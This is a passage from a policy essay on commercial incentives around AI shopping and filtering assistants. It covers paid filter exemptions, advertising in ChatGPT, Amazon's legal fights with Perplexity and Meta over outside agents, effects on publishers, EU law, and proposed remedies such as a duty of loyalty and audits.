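- **Credentials.** Each agent would carry a certificate describing its abilities and identifying someone accountable for it. The certificate could also vouch for a duty to the user.
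- **Shared protocols and clearinghouses.** Agents from different companies could communicate through open standards, while clearinghouses would guard their transactions against fraud, collusion and injected instructions.

### Would an advocate stay loyal?

Kapoor and colleagues concede that the profit motive could lead companies that start with advocates to turn them into platform agents later. In response, they point to their proposed measures and to two advantages of agents. Agents can get around the network effects that keep people on platforms, and a company can build one without a platform's cooperation. Both advantages help a company launch an advocate, but neither gives the company a reason to keep it working for the user.

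A simple calculation shows when loyalty stops paying. Suppose a company earns a subscription of *f* per user and could earn an extra *a* per user by selling exemptions from its filter. If a share *s* of users would leave as a result, selling exemptions pays when

(1 − *s*) × (*f* + *a*) > *f*

This is the same as *s* < *a* ÷ (*f* + *a*). With a $10 subscription and $2 per user from exemptions, the company gains from selling exemptions if fewer than one user in six leaves. If the service is free and has no other income, selling exemptions pays as long as anyone stays.

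Users will leave over a bias only if they notice it. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiments, 22% of people reported bias in the chatbot told to persuade, and 40% did when it also had labels and a warning. If half of those people stopped using the service, it would lose 11% of its users without the labels and warning, and 20% with them. At the prices above, exemptions would be profitable with the 11% loss but not with the 20% loss. Disclosure could therefore restrain a company even if disclosure has little effect on what people buy. No data support the assumption that half would leave, and people who found their assistant hard to replace might well stay.

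Some of the proposed measures would make leaving easier. Open models help most, because another company could offer the same model without the exemptions. Data portability helps less than it first seems to, because a user would need to take her agent's accumulated knowledge of her, in a form another agent could use, as well as her files and messages. Kapoor and colleagues worry that this knowledge will lock her in to a platform agent, but it would also lock her in to an advocate she had used for years.

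Clearinghouses could also become gatekeepers. Kapoor and colleagues deny that clearinghouses would turn into platforms, because platforms bundle many functions and a clearinghouse would have only one. Having one function would limit how far a clearinghouse could extend its power into other markets. But if agents could not trade without its approval, it could still charge high fees or turn them away.

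Their replies therefore do not fully answer the objection, but they do support the more modest claim that an imperfect advocate would usually be better for its user than an agent working for a platform.

### The ad-blocking precedent

Eyeo's ad blocker exempts some advertisements through its Acceptable Ads programme, which shows how a filter can become a business that charges for access. The published criteria include limits on an advertisement's size and placement. Eyeo says most participants pay nothing. Companies that gain more than 10 million additional ad views a month pay a fee, normally 30% of the extra revenue. The exemptions are on by default, but users can switch them off.

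The German publisher Axel Springer challenged the programme in court. In 2016 an appeal court in Cologne ruled that charging for exemptions was an unlawful aggressive practice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed that decision in April 2018 and found no unfair competition. It reasoned that users choose to install the blocker and that publishers can defend themselves, for example by turning away visitors who use it.

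The programme confirms part of the objection. A company that began by protecting users found it could charge the businesses it was blocking, and the courts allowed it. But the harm to users was probably modest, because the advertisements had to meet public criteria and anyone who saw one could change the setting. If an assistant lets a paying shop through its filter, however, the user may see only a recommendation. The 2018 ruling is a weak guide to how courts would treat paid exemptions in assistants, since it applied German competition law to software that people installed to block advertisements.

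### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and extended the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand after March 26. According to *Advertising Will Change AI* (dfewer, 2026), in June logged-in adults on the Free tier and the cheap Go tier saw advertisements, while subscribers to more expensive plans did not. Free users could opt out if they accepted fewer messages a day, but Go subscribers could not opt out.

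OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it will always label advertisements and keep them separate from the answers. It also says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. However, OpenAI itself uses the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her responses to earlier advertisements to choose which advertisements she sees.

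If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT will not behave like the persuading chatbot in the book experiments, which influenced people mainly through what it wrote about each book. dfewer objects that the promise is not binding, and that commercial influence could affect how items are ranked or framed, or which are omitted, without looking like an advertisement. OpenAI had not explained how it would audit the independence of answers over time, or whether outsiders could verify it.

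Auditors could test part of the promise by switching advertising off for randomly chosen accounts and asking every account the same shopping questions. If ChatGPT normally recommended a certain brand in 20% of its answers, about 6,500 answers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%. Software could collect that many quickly. But the test would miss changes that affect both groups, as would happen if OpenAI trained the model to be a little less critical of products in general because advertisers preferred that.

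Google began putting advertisements in its AI-written search summaries in 2024, while Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising. Going without advertising removes one reason to favour sellers, but a company can reverse that policy, and it could still take a commission on purchases.

### Amazon against outside agents

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose built-in assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly entering customers' accounts, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it (quoted in The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

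The early rulings depended on who gains access to a website when an assistant visits it. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her reasoning that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. Her injunction also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

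On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges treated the assistant as a tool and held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). In September the court turned down a further request from Amazon.

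The decision fits the idea that an assistant is an extension of its user, but it doesn't give users a right to use one in an online store. The judges limited their ruling to the anti-hacking laws and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that if websites can enforce such terms strictly, people may break the law by accident in ordinary browsing. He adds that websites need some power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, even if they will claim more of it than they need.

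Amazon soon relied on its terms against another company, Meta, which had launched an assistant called Muse on September 8. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from the service, but Meta declined. On September 20 Amazon began blocking Muse and showing customers a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating its conditions of use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day, accusing it of misleading the Ninth Circuit.

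A federal judge in California has since narrowed Amazon's amended suit against Perplexity but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The decision, reported on December 1, does not settle whether Perplexity broke any law. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on users reaching Amazon through their own computers, so the outcome may depend partly on where the assistant runs.

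Amazon has some reasonable complaints about outside agents. It says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details, and shows people products without considering their shopping history. It also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it argues have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta responds that Muse uses login details from protected storage without being able to see them.

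The later negotiations suggest that security is not the only issue. JawaPos reports that by late November Amazon and Meta were discussing how to restore Muse's access, and that they mainly disagreed about how to present search results and handle advertising. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company might admit outside agents if there was a fair exchange of value. If Meta agreed to carry Amazon's sponsored products, Muse would pass on Amazon's influence because of a contract its users had no part in. Muse is also not an agent advocate, since Meta makes most of its money from advertising.

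Like Amazon, eBay and Kohl's restrict AI agents to varying degrees, while Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify, which runs online shops for other merchants, have welcomed them, according to The Daily Upside. Amazon has its own shopping assistant and a service called Buy for Me that purchases from other brands' websites. TecnoAndroid's *Amazon blocca Muse, l’agente IA di Meta* notes Amazon's reply that brands can opt out of Buy for Me, just as Amazon wants to opt out of other companies' agents.

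The dispute weakens Kapoor and colleagues' claim that a company can build an effective advocate on its own, since a large shop can refuse to deal with the advocate. Requiring agents to carry credentials that identify them would let a shop check who was responsible for each one, but it would also make it easier for the shop to exclude agents that ignored its advertisements. Credentials would help users only if a rule also limited the reasons for turning an agent away.

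A proposed class action filed on November 27 claims that Perplexity's Comet sent the company the full address of every page users visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the claims and that the complaint does not establish that the data was used for advertising. If the claims are true, they show that a company can defend users' freedom to choose an assistant while disregarding their privacy choices.

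### What publishers lose

Publishers depend on visits for advertising and subscriptions, and an assistant's answer can make a visit unnecessary. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of Google searches without an AI summary and in 8% of those with one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of searches that had one. Counting both kinds of link, people clicked about 40% less often when a summary appeared.

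The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google shows them more often for long questions, which people might ask when they want only a quick answer. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of income, since a reader who subscribes is worth far more than one who leaves after ten seconds.

These losses occur whether or not the assistant is defensive, because even a relay that summarises an article accurately keeps the reader away from the page and its advertisements. A defensive assistant could increase the loss by leaving out publishers it distrusts, or reduce it by sending readers to the original when a summary would mislead them.

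The losses could also change what is available for assistants to read. A newspaper that earns nothing from being summarised has a reason to block assistants or charge them for access. A laptop maker or a campaign group wants as many assistants as possible to read its pages, so it will keep those pages free. If enough newspapers withdrew, a larger share of the candidate pool would be material written to persuade, and neither a relay nor a filter could restore the missing articles. Payments to publishers, such as the small fees Kapoor and colleagues imagine, might prevent this.

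### Assistants under European law

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on large companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers for particular services. These services can include virtual assistants, which the Act defines as software that handles requests and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. An assistant that searches shops and places orders seems to fit this definition, but a chatbot that only answers questions from its own training might not.

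A designated gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from other companies, and it must rank on fair and transparent terms. It must also let users easily change default settings that steer them to its own services. Users can authorise another company to receive the data they have generated on the service, and the gatekeeper must provide it free of charge and in real time. For a shopping assistant, this data could include a person's past orders.

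The duties apply only after designation. The Commission's first designations, in September 2023, covered 22 services but no virtual assistant. The usual threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year, so a new company's agent would fall outside the rules until it was large. The Act also does not expressly require a shop to admit outside agents, so it would not clearly settle a dispute like the one over Muse.

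### A relay also leaves things out

The gatekeeper objection, often aimed at filters, also applies to relays, because a relay has to choose what goes into a digest. Its owner can sell places in the digest, favour its own services or make the assistant hard to replace. Amazon has blocked agents without claiming that they filter out manipulation.

Defensive assistants do give their owners more discretion. Anyone with access to the feed can check whether a digest contains the top five posts. A judgement that a charity's appeal was manipulative is much harder to check, and a company could use such judgements as cover for excluding a competitor. So the objection is stronger against hidden judgements than against published rules, and a relay that chooses posts by an undisclosed measure of relevance is not much better than a filter in this respect.

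### Comparing the remedies

In a post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* website, Srinivasan proposes duties of "assistant neutrality", which would regulate how people reach an assistant and what it discloses, but not how it ranks material. The other main options are a legal duty of loyalty, filters that users can inspect and replace, and models that run on the user's own device.

| Remedy | What it would help prevent | What it would leave |
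|---|---|---|
| Assistant neutrality | Device makers tying users to one assistant, and answers with hidden sources | Unfair choices among sources, and silent omissions |
| Duty of loyalty | Secret payments for exemptions, and favouring the owner's products at the user's expense | Honest mistakes, and disputes about what is good for the user |
| Filters users can inspect and switch | Dependence on one company's rules | Users who never look at the rules, and shops that block assistants |
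| Models on the user's device | Secret changes made on a company's servers, and collection of private data | Bias from training or updates, and shops that block assistants |

The 2025 remedies in *United States v. Google* restrict exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and Gemini app but do not regulate how an assistant presents its answers. Srinivasan proposes additional rules. Users could reassign the button or wake word that calls up an assistant, and assistants would have to name the sources behind an answer, with links where feasible. Competing developers could buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair terms, and regulators would publish figures such as the share of answers that name their sources. She thinks the US Federal Trade Commission could impose such duties under its existing power over unfair methods of competition.

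These duties would make it easier to change assistants and to check an answer. But a list of sources shows only what the assistant used. An assistant that drops a cheaper laptop because another maker has paid can still give accurate links for every laptop it recommends. A further duty to record what the assistant left out, and why, would address this. Few users would read the record, but a regulator or a rejected seller could ask to see it.

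A duty of loyalty would address the payment itself. Lawyers and trustees already owe this duty to the people they serve, and the W3C draft would place a similar one on browsers. If the law extended it to assistants, a company that secretly sold exemptions could be sued. The duty is harder to apply when the user's interest is unclear. A user who likes an airline's sales emails could complain if her assistant removed them, while someone trying to save money could complain if it didn't. A court could avoid much of this problem by asking whether the company had an undisclosed conflict of interest, rather than whether each choice was best. Even a company that wanted to comply might fail. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's loyalty.

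With switchable filters, users could choose rules from a consumer group or a newspaper, for example, much as people choose blocking lists for an ad blocker. A filter that sold exemptions would then lose users to competitors, provided that someone noticed. Most users probably won't inspect the rules, just as people in the Compass study rarely adjusted their own settings. But a few experts could inspect them and warn everyone else.

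Kapoor and colleagues doubt that models on personal devices will soon be able to act as full agent advocates. A filter may not need such a capable model, since a very small one did well as a warden in Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations. A user could keep such a warden on her laptop to check a company's larger assistant, and the company would not need to see the warden's notes. The warden would still need updates as sellers changed their tactics, and whoever supplied them would have some of the power that this remedy was meant to remove.

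None of these remedies would force a shop to admit an assistant. That would require an access rule like the one Kapoor and colleagues propose, perhaps with exceptions for agents that endanger accounts or overload a site. Regulators would also need a way to detect unfair filtering. They could send an assistant pairs of messages identical except for the sender, one from a company that paid the assistant's owner and one from a company that did not. If the assistant let through 60% of the paying companies' messages and 50% of the others', about 400 messages from each group would usually be enough to reveal the difference.
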